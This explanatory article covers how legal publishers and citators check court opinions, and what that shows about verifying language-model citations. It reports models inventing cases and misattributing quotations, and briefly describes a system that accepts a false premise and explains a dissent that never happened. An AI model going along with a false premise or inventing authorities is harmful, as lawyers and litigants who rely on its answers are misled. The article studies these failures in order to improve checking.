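# How curated reference services verify sources, and what that shows about checking language model claims

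## What has to be checked before a cited claim can be relied on?

Source verification means checking whether a source supports the claim it is cited for. Scholars, journalists and encyclopedia editors all do this. Lawyers do it more formally than most because, in the United States and other common-law countries, an earlier court decision is a kind of law, and a judge may decide a case based on one. Lawyers call any source they cite in support of a legal claim, such as a statute or a court decision, an authority.

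Publishers such as Westlaw and LexisNexis employ editors who check and organise legal authorities. Language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar products, now answer many of the same questions, but they sometimes cite decisions that no court issued. In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York sanctioned lawyers in 2023 for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, identified more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations and found that the number was still growing. An invented case is the plainest failure, but a citation to a real case can also mislead a court, and detecting that requires a different kind of check.

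### Precedent, holdings and citations

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* distinguishes precedent, where a court follows an earlier decision because the new case is the same, from analogy, where it does so because the new case is similar. No two disputes match in every detail, so lawyers spend much of their effort arguing over which details matter.

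A later court follows the holding, the point of law that the earlier court decided. A published opinion also contains the history of the dispute, remarks on questions the court did not need to settle (dicta), and sometimes a dissent by a judge who lost the vote. A holding binds only some courts. A holding of one of the thirteen federal courts of appeals binds the trial courts under it and, as a rule, later panels of the same court. Judges elsewhere may find it persuasive or decline to follow it.

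Lawyers find an opinion by its reporter citation, which gives the volume and series of the printed reporter and the page where the opinion begins. For example, *Malcolm v. National Gypsum*, cited as 995 F.2d 346, begins on page 346 of volume 995 of the Federal Reporter, second series. A pinpoint citation, or pincite, adds the exact page or pages of a passage. One judge, in a decision on the New York Courts website, cited *Malcolm* at 995 F.2d 346, 350–351, because the list of factors he wanted is on those two pages.

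### Writing a citation from memory, and looking one up

A language model without a search tool writes a citation as it writes any other text, one fragment at a time, with each fragment a likely continuation of what came before. Training adjusts the model's parameters but does not give it an index of cases to consult. The likely continuation is usually right for a landmark decision, whose name and number appear together in thousands of documents. For an obscure decision, the model learns the form of a citation much better than its numbers, so it can produce a believable party name and a real reporter with a page number that belongs to a different case.

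To measure how often this happens, Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight successive default models of the free version of ChatGPT, from late 2023 to late 2025, and looked up the more than 8,000 case citations in the output. They counted a citation as hallucinated, the usual word for false model output, if no such case existed or if the name and number belonged to different cases. The rate fell from around 25% for the early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Newer models also included more citations per document and cited less famous cases. If errors are independent, a brief with twenty citations has about a 22% chance of containing at least one hallucinated citation at the lower rate and about a 74% chance at the higher. The study didn't count subtler faults, so its rates are lower bounds on how often those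 eight models' citations are faulty. It also ends a year before the models now in use, so it doesn't show how often they make these errors.

A curated reference service is a collection whose contents named staff select, check, organise and correct, such as Westlaw, LexisNexis or an edited encyclopedia. In the legal services, an editor writes headnotes, which are short statements of single legal points in an opinion, and files each under a subject heading. A citator, such as Shepard's at LexisNexis or KeyCite at Westlaw, lists the later decisions that cite a case and labels each by whether it followed, distinguished, criticised or overruled that case. Any careful collection also keeps some provenance, the record of where a text came from, who handled it and which version it is.

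Many products now combine the two approaches through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds passages in a collection and a language model then writes an answer from them. The aim is grounding, which means tying each statement in the answer to an identified source that supports it.

### Seven checks

A reader has to check seven things before relying on a cited claim. The table lists them beside the five types of citation error that Liu and colleagues identified by studying court cases about hallucinated citations.

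| Check | What has to be true | Error type in Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The source exists | Non-existent citation |
| Identity | It is the source that the citation names | Case name mismatch |
| Quotation | It contains the quoted words at the cited page | Verbatim misquote; incorrect pincite |
| Support | It supports the claim | Content misrepresentation |
| Applicability | It governs this court, this date and these facts | None |
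| Currency | It is still good law | None |
| Weight | It has the force claimed for it | None |

A citation is fabricated when it names a source that no court or legislature produced. In a 2025 Nevada case, a plaintiff without a lawyer relied on a 1974 decision called *Graham v. Nyquist*, which does not exist. A reader can check whether a case exists by looking it up, but failing to find it proves little if the collection has gaps, as the free ones do.

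It is easy to overlook whether a citation leads to the source it names, because the number may lead to a different, real source. One of the ChatGPT models in the experiment produced a case named *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* at 995 F.2d 348 and assigned it to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, in 1993. That page exists, but it is part of *Malcolm v. National Gypsum*, an asbestos case that starts two pages earlier. *Malcolm* is also a Second Circuit decision from 1993, so a clerk who checked only that the volume and page exist and that the court and year fit would have passed the citation. Lawyers have made the same kind of error in filings. One gave a Pennsylvania case a Westlaw number that belongs to an unrelated case from a federal court in New York.

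A quotation has to be compared word for word with its source. In a Colorado suit against the video game company Take-Two, a plaintiff quoted a sentence about courts' power to punish bad faith and attributed it to *Chambers v. NASCO*, a 1991 Supreme Court decision that does not contain it. The page number matters too, because a reader given the wrong page has to search the whole opinion for the quotation. A federal judge in Ohio warned a lawyer that the court would disregard case citations without a pinpoint page reference.

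To check whether a decision supports a claim, someone has to read the opinion and understand it. In a Pennsylvania defamation suit, a defence lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for the rule that a plaintiff must prove the precise content and origin of the offending words. The decision is real, but the opinion contains nothing on that subject. This is a misattributed citation, which is a reference to a real source that lacks the quoted words or does not support the claim. Support can also be partial, as when a decision backs a narrower statement than the one the lawyer cites it for.

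A cited rule has to apply to the case at hand. A California trial court's order may state a tenant's rights accurately and still have no force in a housing dispute in British Columbia. The stage of a lawsuit also matters, because a standard that governs a pretrial motion may not govern an appeal.

A lawyer who cites a decision has to check its currency, meaning whether it is still good law or something later has displaced it. The Supreme Court's decision in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* supplied the test for abortion restrictions for thirty years, until *Dobbs* overruled it in 2022. A lawyer can find an open overruling on a list, but it is harder to detect that judges have stopped using a decision without saying so. An article in *Judicature*, a journal for judges from Duke University's law school, describes two examples. Various justices disparaged the *Lemon* test, a 1971 standard for disputes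 over government and religion, for decades before the Court abandoned it in 2022. The Court also ignored *Chevron*, which told judges to defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, for years before overruling it in 2024. During those years, a lawyer who called either decision good law would have been formally right but might still have lost.

A source's weight depends on what kind of statement it is and who made it. A lawyer can quote a dissent accurately, cite the right page, and find that it directly supports the point, but a dissent states the view that lost. Dicta, trial-court rulings and textbooks also carry less weight than controlling authority, to varying degrees. Lawyers may argue from any of these sources as long as they do not present them as controlling.

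The first three checks in the table need little more than a reliable copy of the source and some patience, because they only compare text with text. The other four need legal judgment, and checking currency also requires knowing everything that has happened since the opinion came out. Passing an easy check is not evidence that a citation will pass a harder one. The taxonomy of Liu and colleagues ends with the support check, perhaps because they drew it from faults that judges had already noticed in filings, and a judge notices a missing case sooner than a lawyer presenting dicta as a holding.

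### Warrant as a relation between claim, authority and context

The three checks missing from that taxonomy are central to a proposal by Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) in *Position*. They argue that researchers who test legal AI should treat hallucination as a failure of warrant instead of a matter of false facts or missing cases. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin used the word "warrant" in 1958 for whatever licenses the step from evidence to conclusion. Taranukhin and Shwartz write it as a relation W(c, a, k) between a claim c, an authority a (or a note that there is none) and a context k, which includes the jurisdiction, the court, the date, the stage of the proceedings and the kind of person asking. The relation holds when the authority exists, supports the claim, applies in that context, is current on that date and has the status that the answer gives it.

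Their main example shows why context has to be checked separately. Someone loses a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs, with judgment entered on May 1, 2026, and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A system says yes and cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A). That rule exists, covers the right subject, and does set a 30-day limit. But the next subparagraph, 4(a)(1)(B), allows 60 days when a party is the United States, a federal agency or, in many cases, a federal officer. The Department is a federal agency, so the deadline is June 30.

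In the notation, c is "you have 30 days", a is Rule 4(a)(1)(A), and k contains the fact that the opponent is a federal agency, so W fails. If the opponent were a private company instead of the Department, W would hold with the same c and a. Checking the claim against the rule alone therefore can't distinguish the two situations. A person who read the 30-day answer on June 10 would conclude that the right to appeal had gone, with almost three weeks still to run. Someone who lost to a private company and was told 60 days could forfeit the appeal.

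This example is still incomplete. Under Rule 4, printed in full in the Fourth Circuit's *Federal and Local Rules of Appellate Procedure* (2026), certain motions filed after judgment, such as a timely motion for a new trial, postpone the start of the appeal period until the judge has ruled on them. A correct answer therefore depends on the court's docket as well as on who the opponent is.

Taranukhin and Shwartz list eight ways a legal answer can fail, and the seven checks cover six of them. Their existence failure includes both invented cases and invented quotations. Attribution failure corresponds to support, authority status to weight, and temporality to currency, while jurisdiction and procedural posture are both parts of applicability. The other two failures concern the answer as a whole. One is going along with a false premise, as when a user asks why Justice Ginsburg dissented from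 the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage decision and the system supplies reasons, although she joined the majority. The other is giving confident advice when authority is missing or divided, or when the facts are unknown.

For that reason, they separately score how a system responds when warrant is weak. It may answer, narrow the answer, ask for a missing fact, warn, correct the premise or abstain. Abstaining means declining to answer or reporting that no suitable source was found. They do not assume that this is always safe, because a system that only tells the veteran to consult a lawyer says nothing false but withholds a deadline it could have given.

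To test the scheme, Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote six legal questions with three short answers each, then labelled the resulting 42 pairs of claim and authority. One answer to each question applied a default rule and pointed to a real source or a relevant kind of source. All six of these answers passed on existence and relevance, but five failed on warrant. The exception was the appeal against a private company, where the default rule was correct. Because the researchers wrote the answers themselves and chose questions with a trap in them, the result shows that an answer can pass on existence and relevance but fail on warrant, but not how often this happens in real products. They acknowledge this, and add that their case would be weaker if warrant scores rarely changed the verdict that simpler measures give.

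The more practical objection is the time that checking takes. A set of 250 questions requires an estimated 125 to 250 hours of expert work, and that covers a test set in a few narrow areas of law, not the daily output of a working product. Limiting the checks to consequential claims, those whose truth or falsity would plausibly change what the reader does, reduces the burden somewhat. For example, a specific deadline needs a supporting authority, but a general remark that deadlines vary does not.

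### Relying on someone else's word

Few readers carry out all seven checks themselves. They take someone's word for most of them, as people do for most of what they know about history, science or the news. Philosophers call this knowledge from testimony, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out the main dispute about it. One side, which goes back to David Hume, holds that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable. The other, which goes back to Thomas Reid, holds that a hearer may believe what people say unless there is reason to doubt it. The error rates above are hard to reconcile with the second view. A citation from a model that is wrong 6.57% of the time is still probably right, so the rate alone is hardly a reason to disbelieve any particular citation. Checking is justified by the harm that relying on a wrong one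 could do.

Fallis (2004), in *On Verifying the Accuracy of Information*, turned this literature into advice for librarians. He named four areas to consider when judging recorded information, namely authority, independent corroboration, plausibility and support, and presentation. He uses "authority" more broadly than lawyers do, to mean a source's general standing. Language models weaken some of these signs more than others. A fabricated citation can be as well presented as a genuine one, and as plausible, because the model's training rewards plausible text. Checkers therefore have to rely more on corroboration, and it is important that the corroboration be independent.

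The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, explained why with a little probability. Suppose a source X endorses a claim H. The strength of that evidence is the chance that X would endorse H if it were true, divided by the chance that X would endorse it if it were false. When a second source Y agrees, the reader may multiply by a further ratio:

P(Y agrees, given that X endorses H and H is true) / P(Y agrees, given that X endorses H and H is false)

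If Y always repeats X, both probabilities are 1, so their ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. The ratio is also 1 if Y follows X only 80% of the time, provided it does so equally often whether H is true or false. Goldman calls such a Y a "non-discriminating reflector" of X.

As a hypothetical example, if a checking tool approves 90% of sound citations and 10% of bad ones, its approval multiplies the odds that a citation is sound by 9. If a second tool is equally accurate and its mistakes are unrelated to the first tool's, approval from both multiplies the odds by 81. But if the second tool makes the same mistakes on the same citations, the factor stays at 9, even though the tool is just as accurate on its own.

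Shared mistakes are likely when a checker draws on the same source as the thing it checks. Two language models trained on much the same text may both treat a non-existent case as familiar. When one model grades another's legal answers, Taranukhin and Shwartz want experts to confirm the labels on high-risk claims, because audits of legal research tools suggest that automated judges share the failings they are supposed to detect. Retrieval can create the same dependence. Suppose a search returns only the words of Rule 4 that set the 30-day limit, and the system gives that fragment to both the model that writes the answer and the model that checks it. Both will agree on 30 days. A checker who opened the full rule would see that something was missing, because subparagraph (A) opens by making an exception for subparagraph (B).

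Goldman allows that a second source can add evidence even after hearing the first source's reasons. If the second source looks for objections the first never considered and finds that they fail, their agreement counts as evidence because they were in a position to disagree. An editor who starts from a model's draft can therefore still be an independent check on it, as long as the editor then reads the opinion.

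## What do editors at legal publishers do to a court opinion?

Editors at Westlaw and LexisNexis read court opinions, usually before any lawyer has cited them, and prepare the text so that other people can find, cite and check it. Westlaw belongs to Thomson Reuters, which took over the West Publishing Company, and LexisNexis belongs to the information group RELX. Both companies have publicly described their editorial process in marketing documents, the most detailed of which date from 2012 and 2013. These documents are therefore better evidence of who does which job than of how well anyone does it.

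Thomson Reuters explained its process by following one opinion through it. On June 28, 2012, the Supreme Court decided *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius*, the challenge to President Obama's health insurance law, the Affordable Care Act. Hall's *The Westlaw editorial process for case law* collects accounts of that day from the staff, who had been preparing for months.

### Collecting the opinion

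Software does most of the work of receiving new opinions. LexisNexis' *Case Law & Shepard's Editorial Process* (2013), a chart of 29 steps, begins with electronic deliveries from the courts every 15 minutes. The company then converts each file into tagged, searchable text, gives it an identifying number and loads it within hours. Westlaw had the Supreme Court's health care decision online in less than a minute, against a target of five minutes for the Court's cases, according to *Do you have a minute for a landmark case*, a post on Thomson Reuters' Legal Current blog. At both companies, readers can open an opinion before an editor has finished working on it.

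Few opinions get that much attention, and some don't reach the publishers unless somebody goes looking. LexisNexis chooses what to collect partly by importance. In Thomson Reuters' *Chosen by changemakers* (2026), Kate MacEachern, who has worked at the company for more than four decades, describes one such search. A lawyer needed a same-day Westlaw citation for a decision the company had never collected, and MacEachern's team found and published it within hours. Until then, a Westlaw search would not have found the decision, even though it was real.

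When a lawyer sends her a decision, MacEachern still gets her own copy from the court, because the court may have corrected the decision or issued a later order that changes its status. She reports that AI now helps the staff search for decisions and judge which ones matter.

### Correcting the text

At LexisNexis, case-law editors mark unpublished decisions with a banner, tidy the formatting, correct spelling and check for errors in citations and case names. They need approval from the court, or from the official who publishes its decisions, before they change anything substantive. If the court later corrects its opinion, they update their copy.

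West's editors made similar changes. Judge Jacobs of the Second Circuit listed them in *Matthew Bender v. West*, a 1998 case about which parts of a West report a competitor could copy. West rearranged the details of the parties, court and date, and added information about the lawyers. It also noted later events, such as a denied rehearing, and replaced obscure citations with standard ones. Jacobs held that these changes were too routine to be protected by copyright, and observed that West's whole project was to enhance opinions without altering their substance.

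LexisNexis's chart includes five rounds of sampling and auditing but no word-for-word comparison of the published text with the court's file. An error at Thomson Reuters showed why that comparison matters. In April 2016 the company told subscribers that words were missing from decisions it had published since November 2014. Citeblog's *The Thomson Reuters Errata Notice* attributes the error to an upgrade of the software that extracts text from courts' PDF files, which dropped words near page breaks. The list of affected cases grew from about 600 to more than 2,500 in a week. In one, an Illinois criminal case, a sentence about the charges skipped from "three-count indictment" to "lawful justification".

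Thomson Reuters said that none of the errors changed the law in any of the cases. Citeblog replied that most of them made a sentence unintelligible, and that human proofreaders would have noticed them in much less than a year. Editors were presumably reading many of these opinions during those months to write headnotes, so reading for legal points may be a poor way to catch missing words.

LexisNexis avoided the fault because it takes its texts from the courts. Fastcase, Google Scholar and Ravel Law copied West's versions, including the errors. Someone who checked a garbled Westlaw sentence against Google Scholar would have found the same words there, but the match would have been no evidence that the sentence was correct, because Google Scholar was what Goldman calls a non-discriminating reflector. Comparing the sentence with LexisNexis or the court's own file would have shown the error.

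### Linking the citations

The publishers also turn the citations inside an opinion into links. A link can go to whatever case occupies the cited volume and page, so it doesn't confirm that the case there is the one named. Practice Source's *AI & primary materials* reproduces an example from Mary Matuszak, a law librarian. A judge criticising a party's citation errors cited *Hidrofiltros de Mexico v. Rexair* at 335 F.3d 927. LexisNexis linked the citation to *United States v. Riley*, which begins at page 919 of the same volume. Matuszak also found genuine cases without links, because the judge had cited them by one publisher's own numbers.

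LexisNexis (2025) advises users to trust only linked citations and to treat each link as the start of their research. Treating links as a starting point is sound, but trusting only linked citations needs care, because a link may lead to the wrong case and a genuine citation may have no link.

### Synopses, headnotes and Key Numbers

On the day of the health care decision, an analyst first recorded its effect on earlier cases for KeyCite, Westlaw's citator. Two attorney-editors (editors with legal training) then wrote a synopsis and 37 headnotes. Ten classifiers filed the headnotes under 35 subject numbers in 12 legal topics. Other staff worked out which statutes the ruling affected and added links to briefs and oral arguments. The finished version was online before 8 p.m.

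Johanna Smith, a headnote editor interviewed in Thomson Reuters' *Your Efficiency is Our Priority*, explains that a practising lawyer is usually trying to extend the law, while a headnote writer tries to be true to what the court is saying. She describes writing a short summary of the legal standard and the facts, whereas LexisNexis advertises headnotes in the courts' own language. A lawyer who copies a sentence from a summary like Smith's and attributes it to the judge may therefore be quoting words that aren't in the opinion.

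The subject numbers come from the West Key Number System, which classifies American law under more than 100,000 numbered headings. A lawyer who has one useful headnote can find all the others under its number, including those from opinions that use different vocabulary. But editors have to decide what each passage is about, and Colorado Lawyer's *Westlaw's Key Number System* points out that the numbers rest on their interpretation of an opinion, not on the opinion itself. Editors also have to revise the headings as the law changes. They reclassified 300,000 headnotes when they revised the headings on elections, according to Legal Current's *Dan Dabney on reclassifying headnotes in the Key Number System*.

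All the staff and output figures are the publishers' own claims. In 2012, Westlaw classifiers added about 2,300 Key Numbers a day to 250 cases, or roughly nine per case. Thomson Reuters (2022) claimed more than 490,000 headnotes and 550,000 Key Number assignments a year, and the Key Number total is close to the 2012 daily rate over a working year. It also claimed about 1,500 attorney-editors across its legal products. In early 2026, Thomson Reuters' *Compare Westlaw plans* said "hundreds of attorney-editors" supported Westlaw Advantage, its leading research plan. The two staff figures cover different sets of products, so the difference isn't evidence of job cuts. LexisNexis' *About Us* reports more than 2,000 technologists, but that figure doesn't show how many people read opinions.

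### How an invented case entered both databases

In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (June 22, 2023), Judge Castel fined the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* $5,000 over cases that ChatGPT had invented. He discussed the cases by name and attached a copy of one, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, as an appendix, with a watermark forbidding anyone to cite or quote it as legal authority.

The text looked like a decision of the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, with a docket number, three named judges and a reporter citation, 925 F.3d 1339. Castel found that the docket number belonged to another case and that the citation led to a page of *J.D. v. Azar*, a decision from Washington, D.C. The court's clerk confirmed that the opinion was not authentic. The text also made little sense, as it changed from a wrongful death suit to a complaint about an overbooked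 flight and stopped without a conclusion.

A law librarian who was refreshing Westlaw and LexisNexis that night reports in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) that both took in the full text of *Varghese* along with the rest of the order. Both services also turned the citations inside it into links, although several were to other invented cases. Castel had traced those citations one by one. *Varghese* cites *Holliday v. Atlantic Capital* at 738 F.2d 1153, but the case at that page is *Gibbs v. Maxwell House*. It also cites *In re Rimstat* as authority on bankruptcy. That decision exists at the stated page, but it concerns sanctions for lawyers' misconduct. A link made from the volume and page would open *Gibbs* for the first citation and the correct but irrelevant decision for the second.

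Both publishers had copied the court's document accurately. The invented opinion was part of that official document, so a faithful copy had to include it. The usual workflow had no obvious way to handle text that a judge reproduces only to reject. Opinions also go online before editors finish with them, so the text was public before anyone could make an exception.

The librarian emailed contacts at both companies the next morning, though he doubts it made much difference. Within a few days both had replaced the text of *Varghese* with an image of the fake opinion and added disclaimers. The search index can't match words in an image and the linking software can't act on its citations, but readers can still see what the judge attached.

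By June 2026 only one other court had cited *Varghese*. The Fifth Circuit mentioned it as an example in *Fletcher v. Experian* while disciplining a lawyer, and neither database links the citation. The librarian counts this as a success. The image probably helped, but *Mata* was also famous, and most lawyers who came across *Varghese* would have known it was fake.

### Warning notices and the two counts

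Both publishers now put a notice above any decision that they identify as discussing invented citations. The wording has changed several times. In February 2026 the Westlaw editors warned of citations that "are incorrect or do not actually exist". By June they described them as unverified citations, "likely generated by AI tools used by a party or counsel" and not attributable to the court. The new LexisNexis notice refers to "unverifiable citations that may be invalid" and doesn't name a cause. Leaving out the cause is safer, because Westlaw's June wording would be wrong if the judge had introduced the error, as at least one judge has.

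Removing links works better for fabricated citations than for false quotations from real decisions. In *In re Snowflake* (2026), the U.S. Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, which decides whether to bring similar federal lawsuits before one judge, admonished a self-represented plaintiff for misrepresenting or inventing quotations from at least seven decisions. Two of the citations appeared to be fabricated, and they have no links in the Westlaw copy of the order. The other five are still linked, correctly, because those decisions are real. Readers learn only from the panel's footnote that the quotations from them are misrepresented or invented.

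In June 2026 LexisNexis was introducing a pink triangle with a red exclamation mark above decisions with suspect citations, and blocking links from those citations. It also planned to let users jump to the first suspect citation and see what is wrong with it. The company's four labels are a fictional citation, a fictional name attached to a real but unrelated citation, a fictional quotation from a real case, and a fictional holding attributed to a real case. These correspond to the checks for existence, identity, quotation and support.

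Thomson Reuters has given the subject its own Key Number, 46Hk789, which is heading 789, "Use of artificial intelligence", under topic 46H, Attorneys and Legal Services. By June 2026 it held 54 headnotes, far fewer than there were flagged decisions, partly because many rulings on invented citations get no headnotes. The Westlaw copy of the *Snowflake* order, for example, has a warning notice but no synopsis, headnotes or Key Numbers.

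The table gives the librarian's counts of flagged decisions on June 5, 2026. The last row comes from a separate database, kept by the scholar Damien Charlotin, that records American cases where someone misused generative AI in a filing.

| Collection | Federal | State or territorial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LexisNexis, with a warning notice | 673 | 216 | 889 |
| Westlaw, with a warning notice | 645 | 152 | 797 |
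| Charlotin's database, start of June | about 720 | about 340 | 1,058 |

LexisNexis had flagged 92 more decisions than Westlaw, and 64 of those came from state and territorial courts. The editors may have disagreed about what deserves a notice, or the two companies may hold different decisions. Citation counts suggest that coverage explains a good part of the gap. It takes little judgement to see that an opinion cites *Mata*, yet Shepard's, the LexisNexis citator, listed 289 decisions citing it, 9% more than the 265 in Westlaw's KeyCite. The difference in notices was 12%.

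The totals don't show how far the two lists overlap, and finding out would require matching them case by case. At least 92 decisions had a notice on LexisNexis and none on Westlaw, but the teams could disagree about many more if some cases were flagged only on Westlaw. The counts also depend on searching for the exact wording of a notice. The librarian's automatic alert stopped working, which is how he discovered that Westlaw had changed its wording. The new LexisNexis wording was not yet searchable when he counted.

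Both totals understate the number of invented citations in court filings. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, points out that courts miss many of them, notice others without commenting, and comment on some in rulings that never reach Westlaw. Editors can only flag decisions that their company has collected.

### Which of the seven checks editors perform

Editors do some of the work for each of the seven checks. The table shows what they do and what remains for the person who relies on the citation.

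| Check | What editors do | What the reader still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Obtain the opinion from the court | Look elsewhere if the database has no such case |
| Identity | Correct names and citations, and add links | Confirm that the linked case is the one named |
| Quotation | Keep the text and its page numbers | Compare the quoted words with the opinion |
| Support | Summarise the opinion's legal points in headnotes | Decide whether the opinion supports the claim |
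| Applicability | Record the court and the date | Decide whether the rule governs the new dispute |
| Currency | Record appeals and label later treatment | Decide whether a later decision affects the point relied on |
| Weight | Mark unpublished decisions | Separate holdings from dicta and dissents |

Editors come closest to completing the existence check, because they deal with the court directly. They also do much to check whether an opinion is current, since an analyst reads later decisions and labels how each affected earlier ones. In the notation of Taranukhin and Shwartz, W(c, a, k), an editor has the authority a, but the lawyer's claim c and most of the context k do not exist yet.

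For this reason, none of the editorial steps that either publisher describes involves checking whether a case supports a particular lawyer's claim. The Pennsylvania lawyer who cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule on defamation that it does not contain could have opened a perfectly edited copy of the case. Its headnotes might have made him suspicious, because none of them should mention the rule. But a missing headnote doesn't prove that a rule is absent from the opinion, since an editor may have overlooked it or filed it under another subject.

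Headnotes make it much quicker to check whether an opinion supports a claim. A lawyer can scan 37 short statements, pick the relevant one and go straight to that part of a long opinion. But the lawyer may stop at the headnote and rely on an editor's general-purpose reading to answer a specific question. LexisNexis tells customers that the lawyer has to verify every citation before using it.

Editors will come closest to checking whether a source supports a particular claim when they apply LexisNexis's planned label for fictional holdings. Even then, they would be annotating a court decision rather than the lawyer's brief, so in most cases a judge will already have read the cited opinion and found that it doesn't contain the claimed holding.

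## How does a citator decide whether a case is still good law, and how often is it wrong?

Editors can finish an opinion's headnotes within a day, but they have to keep tracking how later courts treat it, because a court can overrule a 1984 decision tomorrow. American lawyers have kept such records since the early nineteenth century. Kirschenfeld (2016), in *Yellow Flag Fever*, traces the idea to the jurist Joseph Story, who suggested printing a letter beside each case in a table, such as D for doubted or O for overruled. According to LexisNexis' *Shepard's Outshines KeyCite as Reliable Citation Service for Legal Research*, Frank Shepard, a publishing salesman, created his index of later citations in the 1870s. Westlaw introduced KeyCite in the 1990s, and Bloomberg Law has a citator called BCite.

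To compile a citator, editors or software find every later citation of a case, read the passage around each one, label what the later court did, and combine the labels into one coloured signal beside the case's name.

### Finding and reading later citations

The Free Law Project, a nonprofit that runs the free case database CourtListener, is building its own citator with language models. Gao (2025), in *Building a Citator with AI, A Progress Report*, explains that even the first step, finding the references to a case, is difficult. An opinion may cite *Miranda v. Arizona* in full once and then refer to it as "Miranda", "id." or "supra", and several cases may have similar names. The project's software finds each reference and sends the model the six sentences before and after it. It also labels the passage as part of the lead opinion, a concurrence or a dissent, since criticism in a dissent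 does not change the law.

Some later opinions belong to the same lawsuit, as when an appeals court reverses the trial judge. Citators call these direct history. Opinions from other lawsuits, called citing references, are harder to label because the later court may only be reporting what a third court did.

Kirschenfeld gives an example from 1975, when a federal court in Ohio listed *Brandenburger v. Thompson* among several decisions that had recognised an exception for lawsuits enforcing important public policies. The court then noted that the Supreme Court had since disapproved the exception. Shepard's correctly labelled this "questioned by", because the Ohio court was reporting the Supreme Court's disapproval. KeyCite labelled it "disagreed with by", which wrongly implies that the Ohio court itself disagreed with *Brandenburger*.

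### From labels to a coloured signal

Shepard's publishes definitions for its labels and assigns each label to a signal. Kirschenfeld quotes four of them, paraphrased here.

| Shepard's label | What the later court did | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguished by | Found that the facts differed or that the law applied differently | Yellow triangle |
| Criticized by | Disagreed with the reasoning or result, perhaps without power to change its force | Yellow triangle |
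| Questioned by | Doubted the case's validity because of later events, such as an overruling | Q in an orange box |
| Overruled in part by | Expressly nullified part of its own earlier decision | Red hexagon |

KeyCite marks negative treatment with only a yellow or a red flag. Kirschenfeld counted 57 different phrases for that treatment in 227 cases with a yellow flag, and he found no published definitions of KeyCite's phrases. A yellow flag can therefore mean that a later court rejected the case's reasoning, or only that the later court had different facts to consider.

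Citators also differ in which courts they count. Midpage, a newer AI product, limits treatment labels to citations from higher courts or the same court, according to its *Citator* documentation. A user sees fewer warnings from courts that had no power over the case, but may not learn that judges elsewhere no longer find it persuasive.

### A case that is wrong on one point and right on another

Most opinions decide more than one legal question. Suppose a state supreme court holds in 1995, in the invented case *Archer v. Bell*, that a landlord must give a tenant 60 days' notice and that a notice taped to the front door counts as delivered. In 2012 the same court decides that 30 days is enough and overrules *Archer* on that point. In 2019 it follows *Archer* on taped notices.

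The signal reflects the most serious label in the list. A simplified version of the rule is

S(a) = max s(tᵢ)

where a is the cited case, tᵢ is the label for the i-th later opinion that cites it, and s ranks labels by seriousness. The 2012 decision makes *Archer* red, and the 2019 decision can't change that. A lawyer who cites *Archer* for the 60-day rule and another who cites it for taped notices both see red, although the second is on firm ground. In the notation of Taranukhin and Shwartz, warrant depends on the claim c as well as the authority a. S depends on a alone, so it can't be right for both lawyers.

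LexisNexis' *Shepard's Citations Service* advises customers that courts rarely overrule a case on every point and often rely on the points that survive. Abernathy's University of San Diego training slides, *Citators*, accordingly define KeyCite's red flag to mean that a document is no longer good for at least one point of law. Both services also list the later opinions behind the signal, so a lawyer who opens the list can usually find out which point is no longer good law.

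A signal can also be too mild. Kirschenfeld records that both services gave a yellow signal to *Mulhall v. Advance Security*, a 1994 federal appeals decision. Bad Law Bot, a simple program at the research company Fastcase that searched opinions for set phrases, had found a later opinion stating that the appeals court had overruled *Mulhall* "on other grounds" in 2003. A lawyer relying on the overruled part would have seen only a yellow signal.

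Some newer products start from the passage instead of the case. Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026) describes a citator from Filevine, a legal software company, in which users highlight the sentence they plan to rely on. The software follows citations to the opinion and searches for opinions with similar reasoning, and language models describe any conflict. If a lawyer highlighted the sentence on taped notices in *Archer*, the software should report no conflict.

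That lawyer might not learn that the court had overruled *Archer* on the notice period. Filevine's product manager confirmed this could happen when a court reverses a case on an unrelated holding. The chief executive suggested highlighting the whole opinion would probably reveal the reversal, but said the company had not tested this. Opposing lawyers will notice a partial overruling, so a lawyer needs to know about it even when it doesn't affect the point at hand.

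### Hellyer's comparison of three citators

In 2018 Paul Hellyer, a librarian at William & Mary Law School, published what he believed was the largest statistical comparison of how citators judge whether a case is still good law. He began with 73 published decisions that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, issued in January 1984, according to Filevine's *Open Letter to Users of Westlaw and LexisNexis* (2026). He then collected every later citation of them that Shepard's, KeyCite or BCite had labelled negative, which gave him 357 citing relationships, each pairing a later opinion with the earlier case it cited. He read the later opinions and judged for himself how they treated the earlier cases.

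All three services marked the treatment as negative in only 53 of the 357 relationships, or 15%. They agreed on the kind of negative treatment in 40, or 11%. Hellyer also scored each service against his own reading, counting a failure when it omitted the relationship, labelled it positive or neutral, or called it negative but described it wrongly. Legal Tech Monitor reports failure rates of 33% for Shepard's, 38% for KeyCite and 72% for BCite.

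Kristina Niedringhaus, who reviewed the study for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, reports that the omissions involved unpublished opinions, which matter less to most lawyers. The larger problem was that services misdescribed some later opinions they had found. The Supreme Court later overruled four cases in the sample. Each service misdescribed at least one of these overrulings, and one misdescribed three.

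When a service recorded an overruling as something milder, the error sometimes carried over to its entries for later opinions that mentioned the overruled case. Presumably an editor who doesn't know that a case has been overruled is less likely to recognize a passing remark about the overruling. The entries then seem to show several opinions agreeing independently, although they share one source of error.

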